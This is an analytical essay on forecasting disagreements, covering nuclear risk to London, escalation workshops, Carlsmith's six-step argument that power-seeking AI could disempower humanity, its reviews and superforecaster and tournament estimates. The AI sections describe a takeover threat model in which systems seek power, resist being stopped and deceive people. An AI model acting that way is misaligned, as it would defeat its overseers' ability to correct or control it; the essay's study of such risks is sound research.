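Yagudin and Sempere replied in the comments on Scoblic's review. They praised his knowledge of the countries and weapons involved, but thought he was weaker at turning it into probabilities. They said two points together accounted for the order-of-magnitude difference between the forecasts.

The first point was the chance of escaping London. The forecasters meant readers who would leave at early signs of danger, and they linked to a list of events that would make the podcast host Robert Wiblin leave the city. Scoblic had understood the question to mean escaping after nuclear war had begun but before it reached London. He agreed that people who followed Wiblin's list would have a much better chance, though he wondered how many would do so and whether they could stay away for months. The forecasters' reply is largely right on this point. Replacing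 his 70% chance of failing to escape with their 25% lowers his total from 370 micromorts to about 132. The forecasters said that this adjustment put him within the range of their own estimates, although 132 is slightly above their highest, 112.5.

The forecasters also questioned the baseline, the yearly risk of nuclear war before the invasion of Ukraine. In a 2019 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez had averaged estimates from experts and forecasters to get a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Scoblic had suggested raising this to 0.65% because relations had deteriorated. The forecasters replied that Rodriguez had used the arithmetic mean, and that the geometric mean of the odds would give 0.13%. A lower baseline should lead to a lower final estimate, and they thought this could explain a further factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic accepted the point and said it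 would lower his estimate of the risk of nuclear war a bit. He admitted he had not looked into the details of Rodriguez's analysis.

But Scoblic had not used Rodriguez's figure to calculate his total. He got 1.25% by multiplying a 5% chance of conventional war by a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, and averaging her sources differently changes neither number. The baseline could still serve as a check on the 1.25%. If 0.13% is right for an ordinary year, 1.25% is nearly ten times the normal risk, which is about the highest multiple possible, by Yagudin's argument, for a crisis that had a one-in-ten chance of happening.

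The two sides differed by a factor of only 1.6 on the chance of an exchange, so agreeing on it could have narrowed the gap between their totals by no more than that factor. If Scoblic had adopted the forecasters' figures for both the exchange and the escape, his total would still have been 85 micromorts, about three and a half times theirs, because he gave London a 65% chance of being hit and they gave it 18%.

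The forecasters' two corrections can bring the totals closer than this, but only at the top of their range. If Scoblic divides his 1.25% by three, he gets about 0.4% a year, half the forecasters' estimate. Together with the change to the escape figure, this gives a total of about 44 micromorts, less than twice theirs. But he would then be more optimistic than the forecasters about nuclear war breaking out, which would offset his greater pessimism about escalation without reducing that disagreement.

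In a note added to the March forecast, Samotsvety nevertheless repeated that the two corrections explained the difference. It called the review a good sign overall, partly because experts are generally more pessimistic than forecasters. It also said that some of the forecasters had "updated somewhat" on other disagreements, but it gave no figures and left the published estimate at 24 micromorts.

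### Starting from ignorance

The disagreement about escalation became an argument about what probability to use when there is almost no evidence. Scoblic thought it was reasonable to start at 50% for a strike on London, given how much experts disagreed, and then moved up to 65%. Yagudin and Sempere objected that a hard question doesn't automatically deserve a probability near 50%. They listed four ways a nuclear conflict might end: as a one-off accident, within Ukraine, within Europe, or with escalation to places such as London. They argued that someone who knew nothing more should give each outcome 25%. They then went below 25% for the last one, because a strike on London would probably lead to a strike on Moscow and both sides would want to avoid that.

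Scoblic replied that the answer depends on how someone lists the possible outcomes. One could divide "within Ukraine" into a single battlefield, a single region and the whole country. Each added way of containing the war makes escalation look less likely, without any new evidence about war. If the list has one entry for a strike on London and five for containment, equal probabilities give London about 17%, which is almost exactly the forecasters' aggregate.

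This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to prefer any possibility should treat them all as equally likely. It also undermines Scoblic's starting point, because "hit" and "not hit" is just another way of dividing the possibilities. The forecasters were right that a question's difficulty is no reason to answer 50%, but their four-way list is no better a reason to answer 25%.

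Scoblic and the forecasters also disagreed on substance, sometimes drawing opposite conclusions from the same premise. Scoblic thought that Britain would probably (more than 70%) answer a strike on London with one on Moscow. He saw this as part of how a war could escalate, with further and larger strikes on London, while the forecasters saw it as a reason for Russia not to attack. He added that each side might want to fire first if it feared losing its weapons on the ground, even though both would prefer no war. The forecasters raised their estimate "a bit" because his was higher and they had little experience with the logic of nuclear war.

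They also disagreed about whether the history of close calls could help estimate the risk. Scoblic considered nuclear war nearly a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for situations where past statistics can't support a probability. The forecasters thought Laplace's rule gave at least a starting point. A comment under the review applied the rule twice to a list of 16 close calls since 1953, which gave a 24% chance of a close call in any year and a nearly 6% chance that a given close call ends in a detonation. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of about 1.4%.

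Sempere got the same result without using close calls at all, because the number of close calls hardly affects the answer. If there have been *n* close calls in 69 years and none led to war, the rule gives (*n* + 1)/71 for another close call and 1/(*n* + 2) for that one turning into a war. The product is always a little less than 1/71. More close calls make the next one seem more likely, but they also suggest that each one is less dangerous. When a reader of the March forecast brought up India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan, a forecaster replied in the comments on Samotsvety's post that an eighth such incident should raise one's estimate by only about 1%. This holds only if all close calls are equally dangerous, and few historians of the Cuban missile crisis would accept that assumption. Scoblic asked whether anyone had tested such methods on rare events in the real world.

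### The October 2022 update

By October, Russia was losing ground in Ukraine and had declared several occupied regions part of its territory. Samotsvety made a new forecast with seven people, four of whom had taken part in March. This time the forecasters began with Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, asked whether nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine, and finally asked whether London would be hit. They answered each question for two time limits:

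| Step | Up to one month for each step | Up to one year for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| London is then hit | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The March forecast had implied a 0.012% chance of a strike on London within a month (0.067% × 18%). The new figure of 0.02% was less than twice as high and covered up to three months. The group recommended leaving London if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

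There is little sign that Scoblic's review changed these numbers. The new first step was Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, not the conventional war with NATO he had proposed. The estimates for London once the conflict had spread were 14% and 23%, on either side of the 18% from March and far below his 65%. Samotsvety did ask the forecasters for their main reasons this time, "following up on previous feedback", but did not say whose feedback it was.

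The update also misreported his forecast. It listed him as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month and a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year, and his figures imply about a 0.07% chance of a strike on London within a month. Anyone who compared the two forecasts using the update would have thought him almost fifty times more pessimistic than he was.

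The chance of escape is a more ambiguous case. The update's template for calculating one's own risk used a 50% chance of getting out in time, down from 75% in the March forecast. When a reader asked about the 50%, Sempere called it a default and mentioned the group's earlier 75%, "a critic" at 30% and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at 50%. He did not say that the critic had persuaded him. The reader pointed out that the critic's 30% applied to someone who stayed until Russia and NATO were already exchanging nuclear strikes, the misunderstanding that Scoblic had cleared up in the spring.

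Readers without special knowledge of nuclear weapons found clearer errors. Samotsvety (2022) first put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month at 8.6%. The individual estimates were 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%, and one reader noticed that the stated method could not produce 8.6% from them. The geometric mean of the odds, leaving out the highest and lowest estimates, is about 1 to 18, or 5.3%. The same mistake made the one-year figure 23% instead of 16%. After the corrections, the chance of a strike on London fell from 0.055% to 0.02%, a change about as large as the disagreement with Scoblic over evacuation.

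Another reader checked whether each forecaster's answers were consistent. One had given a 1 in 100,000 chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a year of a Russian strike, while the next lowest answer was 1.5%. The forecasters had also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October, and their aggregate of 0.066% was more than three times what they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For one forecaster, the direct answer was 48 times the product. The reader judged that only three of the seven passed all the checks, and that the averaging was mainly filtering out answers that people hadn't thought through. A member of the group replied that some inconsistency was to be expected when working quickly, and that dropping the extremes had removed the worst outliers, which supports the aggregate but not the individual forecasts.

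Sempere did come to take one expert's forecast more seriously, though not Scoblic's. A former senior US official had earlier told him there was a 20% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by the end of the year. Sempere thought this was too high at the time, but in October he wrote that it had been a reasonable belief and that he regretted not deferring to the official more.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine over the following year, so the group's 16% forecast is one of the few numbers in the case that can be scored. But a single outcome is very weak evidence about whether that forecast, or the official's 20%, was sensible at the time.

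### Forecasting escalation with experts in the room

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, later asked whether disagreement on this scale was normal. Their report, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), describes three one-day workshops held in 2024 on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Thirty-six people took part in all, among them Scoblic and Rosenberg.

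Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next. The thresholds were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also add probabilities for skipping a threshold, such as going straight from an alert to an attack on the United States. They discussed how each threshold might be crossed but kept their numbers private to avoid anchoring on each other's, and they could revise their numbers until they submitted them.

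The estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, about twenty in the case of an attack on a US state during one of the China crises. Much of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. The differences were so large that the researchers could not tell whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia.

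Participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. In discussion, most said that escalation was very hard to predict. But their estimates implied an average 70–75% chance that an all-out war, if it came, would follow whichever of 16 possible paths each participant considered most likely. For every crisis, the group as a whole named five to eight different paths as the most likely. In one of the North Korea crises, one participant was almost certain that an attack on the United States would come with no intermediate steps, and another was certain that it would come only after every step in turn.

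They also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Some gave the same chances of further escalation in all four crises, as if the cause of the conflict would no longer matter. Others expected the course of a nuclear war to depend heavily on what the two sides were fighting over.

The workshops provide some indirect evidence on the disagreement between Scoblic and the forecasters. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's use in the region and was least likely to reach a US state. Since there were three possible outcomes, this ranking implies a chance below one in three that a nuclear war, once begun, would reach a US state. That is closer to Samotsvety's 18% for London than to Scoblic's 65%. However, the workshops counted even a nuclear test outside the adversary's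 own territory as nuclear use, and a test is much easier to contain than the deadly exchange in the London forecast. London is also closer than any US state to the likely battlefields of a war with Russia, so the comparison supports the forecasters only modestly.

Carnegie Endowment researchers found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates. In Rodriguez's sample, by contrast, the superforecasters' estimates were about ten times lower than the experts', and the London forecasters had cited experts' general pessimism in support of their own forecast. But the Carnegie researchers had so few participants, whose answers varied so widely, that they could easily have missed a tenfold difference between the groups. In discussion, however, the nuclear experts expected a conflict to unfold quickly, and some said a one-year time limit would hardly have changed their answers.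 The forecasters expected events to move more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered their estimates.

The researchers attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about escalation, not to the method. They may be right, but they also report that some participants didn't understand conditional probability at first and still struggled with it after practice. The forecasts therefore reflect both participants' beliefs about war and their difficulty expressing those beliefs as numbers, and the workshops had no way to separate the two. For future studies, the researchers suggest letting participants share and debate their probabilities. They warn that any convergence might come from social pressure or a lack of confidence with probabilities rather than from better arguments.

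## One author's estimate of AI risk, reviewed by specialists and superforecasters

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems would take power from humanity and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe need not involve extinction. The London forecast had one expert reviewer, whereas a foundation collected thirteen reviews of Carlsmith's estimate and then paid for 21 superforecasters to put their own numbers on every step of the argument. All the estimates in this case reflect what people believed between 2021 and 2023.

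### Six steps to a catastrophe

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seize it and to resist anyone trying to stop it. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence.

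Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070. Carlsmith relied here on his own forecast of AI progress, his colleagues' research and expert opinion.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People have strong incentives to build them. Most of the remaining 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work without this kind of planning.
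3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
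6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of curiosity. He also warned that his best guess moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that pessimistic values for every premise gave a figure of around 40%. He published the probabilities mainly so that people could show where they disagreed.

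### What the invited reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and employed Carlsmith, asked for the reviews. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve that the reviewers agreed to publish. These reviewers included philosophers such as David Thorstad, David Wallace and Christian Tarsney; people working on AI safety or policy, such as Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel; and an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous computer scientist. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to publish it. The reviewers were not entirely independent of the forecast, since Garfinkel and Soares had both given Carlsmith comments on earlier stages of the work.

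Soares's and Thorstad's totals were much further apart than those of the two sides in the London case. Soares, who gave the Harvard talk described earlier, reached 77%. Carlsmith later reported Thorstad's total as 0.00002%, or one in five million, which makes Soares's nearly four million times higher. Thorstad came to think even his own figure was too high, and he doubted that estimating AI risk made methodological sense at all.

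Aschenbrenner (2021), one of the optimists, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that correcting dangerous AI would be much easier than Carlsmith assumed. A misaligned system would appear in a world full of other AI systems, companies and armies, all competing with one another. He compared it to China and Amazon, which are powerful and pursue aims many people don't share, but are kept in check by rivals and the law. Governments could also cut off a rogue system's computing power by using the navy to intercept chip shipments or by firing missiles at data centres. He thought disaster would require either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

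Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents doesn't protect those who can no longer compete. No single human rules the world, and humans check one another's power, but chimpanzees still have no say. He also thought it was obvious why many systems might fail together. If nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Because training a system takes far more computing power than running it, a trained system might be dangerous even with only a small share of the world's chips.

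This part of the disagreement depends heavily on whether advanced AI systems are like large corporations or are to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Existing institutions have a good record of containing corporations, but that record is of little use if the second comparison is right. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Carlsmith had data that could decide between the two.

Another optimist, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was least convinced by instrumental convergence. This reviewer also pointed out that networks of people and machines carry out large projects such as the International Space Station, and that AI might automate such projects with networks of separate systems. Any dangerous behaviour might then come from interactions between the systems, and keeping humans involved would work better as a safeguard than it would against a single scheming system. Carlsmith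 called part of this argument important and agreed that such a world would be more reassuring.

The same reviewer could not tell which outcomes counted as humanity's "permanent disempowerment". One test case was a society, imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computer emulations of human brains do all the work. Carlsmith answered that it depended on whether the emulations counted as human and how deliberately people had handed over power. If reviewers pictured different outcomes, some of the differences between their probabilities for the last two premises come from interpreting the question differently. Carlsmith's account of why people might use AI systems they knew to be misaligned changed this reviewer's mind more than anything else in the work.

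Thorstad later set out five challenges to mathematical results meant to support instrumental convergence, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Soares had co-written one of the two models Thorstad examined. Carlsmith has since conceded that his 2021 work paid too little attention to the trade-offs facing an AI that is not yet all-powerful, which might judge that trying to seize power was not worth the risk.

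Soares objected from the other side. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has only three premises. The first is about whether the systems arrive, the next about whether alignment is hard, and the last combines the remaining steps:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
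| Systems arrive by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Misaligned ones cause the catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Soares expected AI to pass quickly from harmless to unstoppable. He gave the example of a system that designs microscopic machines to kill everyone. He argued that an AI that understands 90% of the design can't do 90% of the damage, so its failure would give little warning of what a slightly better system could do. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually. The first powered planes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet, and only later ones could cross the Atlantic. If AI develops like that, people will see smaller disasters first and have some chance to respond.

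Most of the hope Soares had came from the possibility that AI would arrive later than he expected. His numbers imply a 90% chance of catastrophe once the systems exist, compared with 7% for Carlsmith's three-step version.

### Whether a list of steps makes disaster look unlikely

Soares also thought that Carlsmith's method had lowered his estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on the book about AI and extinction, had named this problem the multiple stage fallacy. A person commits it by dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a small one. At 50% per step, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the event.

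Multiplying the conditional probabilities is valid if they are right, so the criticism is that people estimate them badly. People may be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, which lowers the product a little more with each step they add. They may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

An example shows the size of this second error. Suppose AI developers are either careless or careful, with equal probability. Each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance if they are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful. Someone who considers each step separately gives each one a 50% chance, and multiplies these to get 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 26%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that the developers are careless. After two steps they are very probably careless, so the third has a 76%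 chance instead of 50%.

A disaster can also happen without every step on the list. Carlsmith had raised all of these problems himself and called the product of his probabilities a lower bound. He had also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and had added the three-premise version partly as a check. That version gave about the same result as the six-step one, although he admitted he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

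Soares was not reassured, because under the restated list humanity would still survive if any one item went well. He thought survival instead required several things to go right. To illustrate, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. He stressed that these weren't his real numbers. Someone who chooses moderate probabilities can get a high or low risk depending on which outcome they break into steps.

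Carlsmith found the example helpful but saw that it had the same weakness as his own list. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also argued that some claims do require many things to be true. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a tiny probability, and dividing it into parts correctly shows why. He thought the AI argument required at least three things to be true: the systems arrive, aligning them is hard, and people fail to cope.

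The reviews themselves suggest that the number of steps explains only part of the disagreement. Soares used Carlsmith's own three premises and still reached 77%, so almost all of the distance between them comes from different beliefs about AI. Eli Lifland, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, kept all six premises and reached a total six times as high as Carlsmith's:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.30

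Lifland agreed with Carlsmith about when the systems would arrive and about whether humanity losing power would be a catastrophe. Their differences on alignment difficulty (75% for Lifland, 40% for Carlsmith) and disempowerment (80% and 40%) account for three-quarters of the gap between their overall estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, including routes outside the six premises, at 35–40%.

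Even so, Lifland believed that the six premises lowered readers' estimates. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, that would mean a position in which nobody is likely to build a system that takes over. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would succeed, which makes it easy to neglect how many people might build one. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

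Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future was too broad a question because it would include human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he accepted that he could have said more clearly that safety requires a state in which no one deploys such a system. Lifland agreed about the unrelated disasters but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent the obvious disasters.

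There is also a case for breaking forecasts into steps. A reader with forecasting experience said that skilled forecasters often do this for geopolitical questions, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Going through the steps usually lowers their estimates and makes them more accurate. But those questions are resolved within months, and nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes that would show whether lower estimates are more accurate there too.

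### Disagreeing with AI safety researchers

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Carlsmith's 5% estimate in a public discussion soon after it appeared. The estimate meant Carlsmith was 95% sure there would be no such disaster by 2070, which Bensinger thought was far too confident. He asked what the world would look like if the danger were real, and what evidence would show it. He also worried that people in the effective altruism movement gave low numbers in public because they feared sounding like cranks.

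Bensinger believed that most AI safety researchers put the risk above 10%, and he argued that anyone who gave a much lower number should admit to disagreeing with most specialists and explain why. Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's belief didn't match his evidence about researchers outside Bensinger's institute, several of whom he had consulted. The published estimates that came to mind were 5% and 10%.

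Bensinger was closer to right about what these researchers believed. After a survey, another participant in the discussion summarised their average view as a risk of about 30%, slightly lower than Bensinger had expected but apparently well above what Carlsmith's advisers believed.

Carlsmith did not think the researchers' opinion deserved as much weight as that of the climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, who have detailed quantitative models and a well-understood mechanism. People who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to choose to work on AI safety, which suggests a lower figure than the researchers give. Another reader pointed out that the correction could go the other way. If some people are better at noticing danger early, they might join the field first and also be more accurate. Carlsmith had acknowledged the same selection problem among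 his own friends and colleagues, most of whom worried about AI.

He told Bensinger that he would raise his estimate if an expert body like the climate panel, or people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead, agreed on a higher one. He also distinguished his best guess from the number a cautious person should plan for. Planning for the higher estimates might be sensible, but raising a forecast to be on the safe side would make it less honest.

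### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying, without explanation, that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had received several reviews by then, but he did not publish Lifland's until October 2022.

Carlsmith explained the change in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He wrote that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that his 5% estimate was too low. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070. Together, the two figures implied that he would still be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe if those systems did exist. When he imagined facing machines that outclassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that level of confidence implied.

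This resembles Bensinger's complaint that Carlsmith was too confident of a good outcome, but in the essay Carlsmith doesn't attribute the change to Bensinger or to any of the reviewers, although he thanks Aschenbrenner for comments. The reviewers' arguments may still have influenced his estimate. On the evidence he gives, though, the largest change in his forecast came from comparing two of his own numbers and finding that he didn't believe what they implied.

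The essay also covers when people should expect their own probabilities to change. A careful forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they expect that average to be higher, they should raise their estimate today. This limits how likely they can consider a large increase. Suppose someone's probability is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will rise to *k* times *p*. Those cases contribute *q* × *k* × *p* to the average, which can't be more than *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*k*. A forecaster should therefore see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold.

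The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. A mile downstream, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that they will find no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero. The average of their possible new estimates, weighted by probability, is still 8%.

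Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position, and should expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. The effect was small for Carlsmith. On his 2021 numbers, being certain that the systems would arrive would have raised his estimate from 5% to about 8%, so faster AI progress alone could hardly explain a rise to more than 10%. He had also become more pessimistic about what would happen after the systems arrived.

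By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was unlikely to double. He wondered whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, and concluded that he might have been wrong before. He thought it better to admit this than to stay close to an old number for consistency's sake. He applied the same reasoning to Thorstad, whose estimate was one in five million. Thorstad should have seen at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of that estimate ever reaching 1%, but if he did become alarmed, Carlsmith hoped he would adopt whatever estimate then seemed right, regardless of the old one.

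A contradiction between two probabilities is a good reason to change one of them, but it doesn't show which one. Carlsmith resolved the contradiction in his own estimates by trusting the fear he expected to feel. He recognised that this can mislead, because someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will be terrified on the plane but shouldn't conclude that it is likely to crash. He trusted his future self about AI because he would have seen much more of it by then. This is a reasonable judgment about himself, but other people can't easily check it.

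### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report and make their own predictions. In May 2023 their median answers differed from Carlsmith's in both directions:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
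| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the premises | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 30% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their estimates imply a 42% chance that people will be able to build powerful planning systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their low estimate of the overall risk therefore comes from the second half of the argument.

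The superforecasters reached their estimate by expecting people to cope. Even if the earlier premises held and safe AI proved much harder to build, they gave a 25% chance that misaligned systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5% chance that humanity would then permanently lose power. Carlsmith's figures were 65% and 40%. Multiplying each pair gives a 1.3% chance of permanent disempowerment for the superforecasters and 26% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters' view is close to Aschenbrenner's, which was that competition, governments and lesser disasters would bring about a correction in time. Carlsmith also expected warnings and some effective responses, but he doubted that countries would cooperate or that cautious developers could hold back while reckless ones went ahead.

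Unlike the others, the last premise is largely about values and definitions. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Some may think a world run by AI could still be good, and others may have pictured a milder loss of power than Carlsmith did. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%, without any change in their beliefs about what AI will do.

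The product of their premises is only a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. This looks like a mistake in arithmetic, but medians don't have to multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people estimate two steps:

| Person | Step one | Step two | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 8% |

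Each person's arithmetic is correct, but the median total is 8%, while the medians of the two steps multiply to 4%. B gave the middle answer on each step but has the lowest total of the three. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median total. If the three people answer 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, and 50% and 50%, the medians multiply to 25%, but the median total is 5%.

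The survey also asked directly for an overall probability, and respondents' answers may not have matched the product of their own steps. Some may have hesitated to write a number far below 1%. Others may have raised their answer to account for routes to disaster they had underrated when answering step by step, which would fit the multiple stage fallacy. Samotsvety's direct estimate of a strike on London was likewise about three times the product of its steps. The medians alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so they don't justify treating 0.2%, rather than 1%, as the group's real view.

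The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of getting out of control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though the same warning about medians applies. This is higher than 1% partly because it allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen. The 40% is half their figure for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, which need to beat humans only at some important tasks.

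### Why Carlsmith moved only "somewhat"

Carlsmith's estimate had been above 10% since May 2022, at least ten times the superforecasters' 1%. Good Judgment's results instead compared the 1% with his 2021 estimate of 5%, a fivefold difference. An equal-weight average of 10% and 1% in log-odds would be about 3%. Carlsmith said that he had updated "somewhat" but not heavily, and he gave no new number, so nobody can calculate how much weight he gave the superforecasters' views.

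His first reason was that he had read the superforecasters' written arguments and found them mostly unpersuasive. That is a good reason to resist an argument, but he was judging criticism of his own work. The reviews are public, and a reader who finds the case for human correction stronger than he did should arrive at a lower estimate.

He was also unsure how far to trust a superforecaster's number alone on a question about 2070, because superforecasters' records come from questions that resolve much sooner. The early results of the 2022 tournament give this doubt some support, but it applies to him as well, since he has no record of forecasting AI catastrophes either. He compared himself to the experts in that tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them at length.

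The author had already made some allowance for thoughtful people who disagreed with him. In 2021 he called this allowance hazy and hard to make. His estimate had more than doubled since then, and he did not say whether the higher number still included the same allowance.

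## Months of argument between experts and superforecasters

Carlsmith weighed the superforecasters' reasons by reading them, whereas experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued with superforecasters directly about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and offered prizes for persuading people. The two groups' forecasts were still far apart at the end, and in 2023 the institute recruited a smaller group to find out why.

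### The tournament of 2022

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar swap these two counts in a post on the AI results. This must be a mistake, because their own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Each team wrote a summary of the main reasons its members had given. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

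These were the median forecasts for 2100, with catastrophe and extinction defined as before:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The expert figures for AI come from only about 30 specialists in the subject. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But a reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted median estimates for extinction through nuclear war of 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters, a factor of 7.4, which is almost the same as for AI. Participants who thought one hazard especially dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for the others. Part of the disagreement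 therefore seems to be about how easily humanity could be wiped out at all, which special knowledge of AI can't explain.

The relative gap on AI was also much smaller for later dates. The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%. The ratio fell to 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for extinction by 2100.

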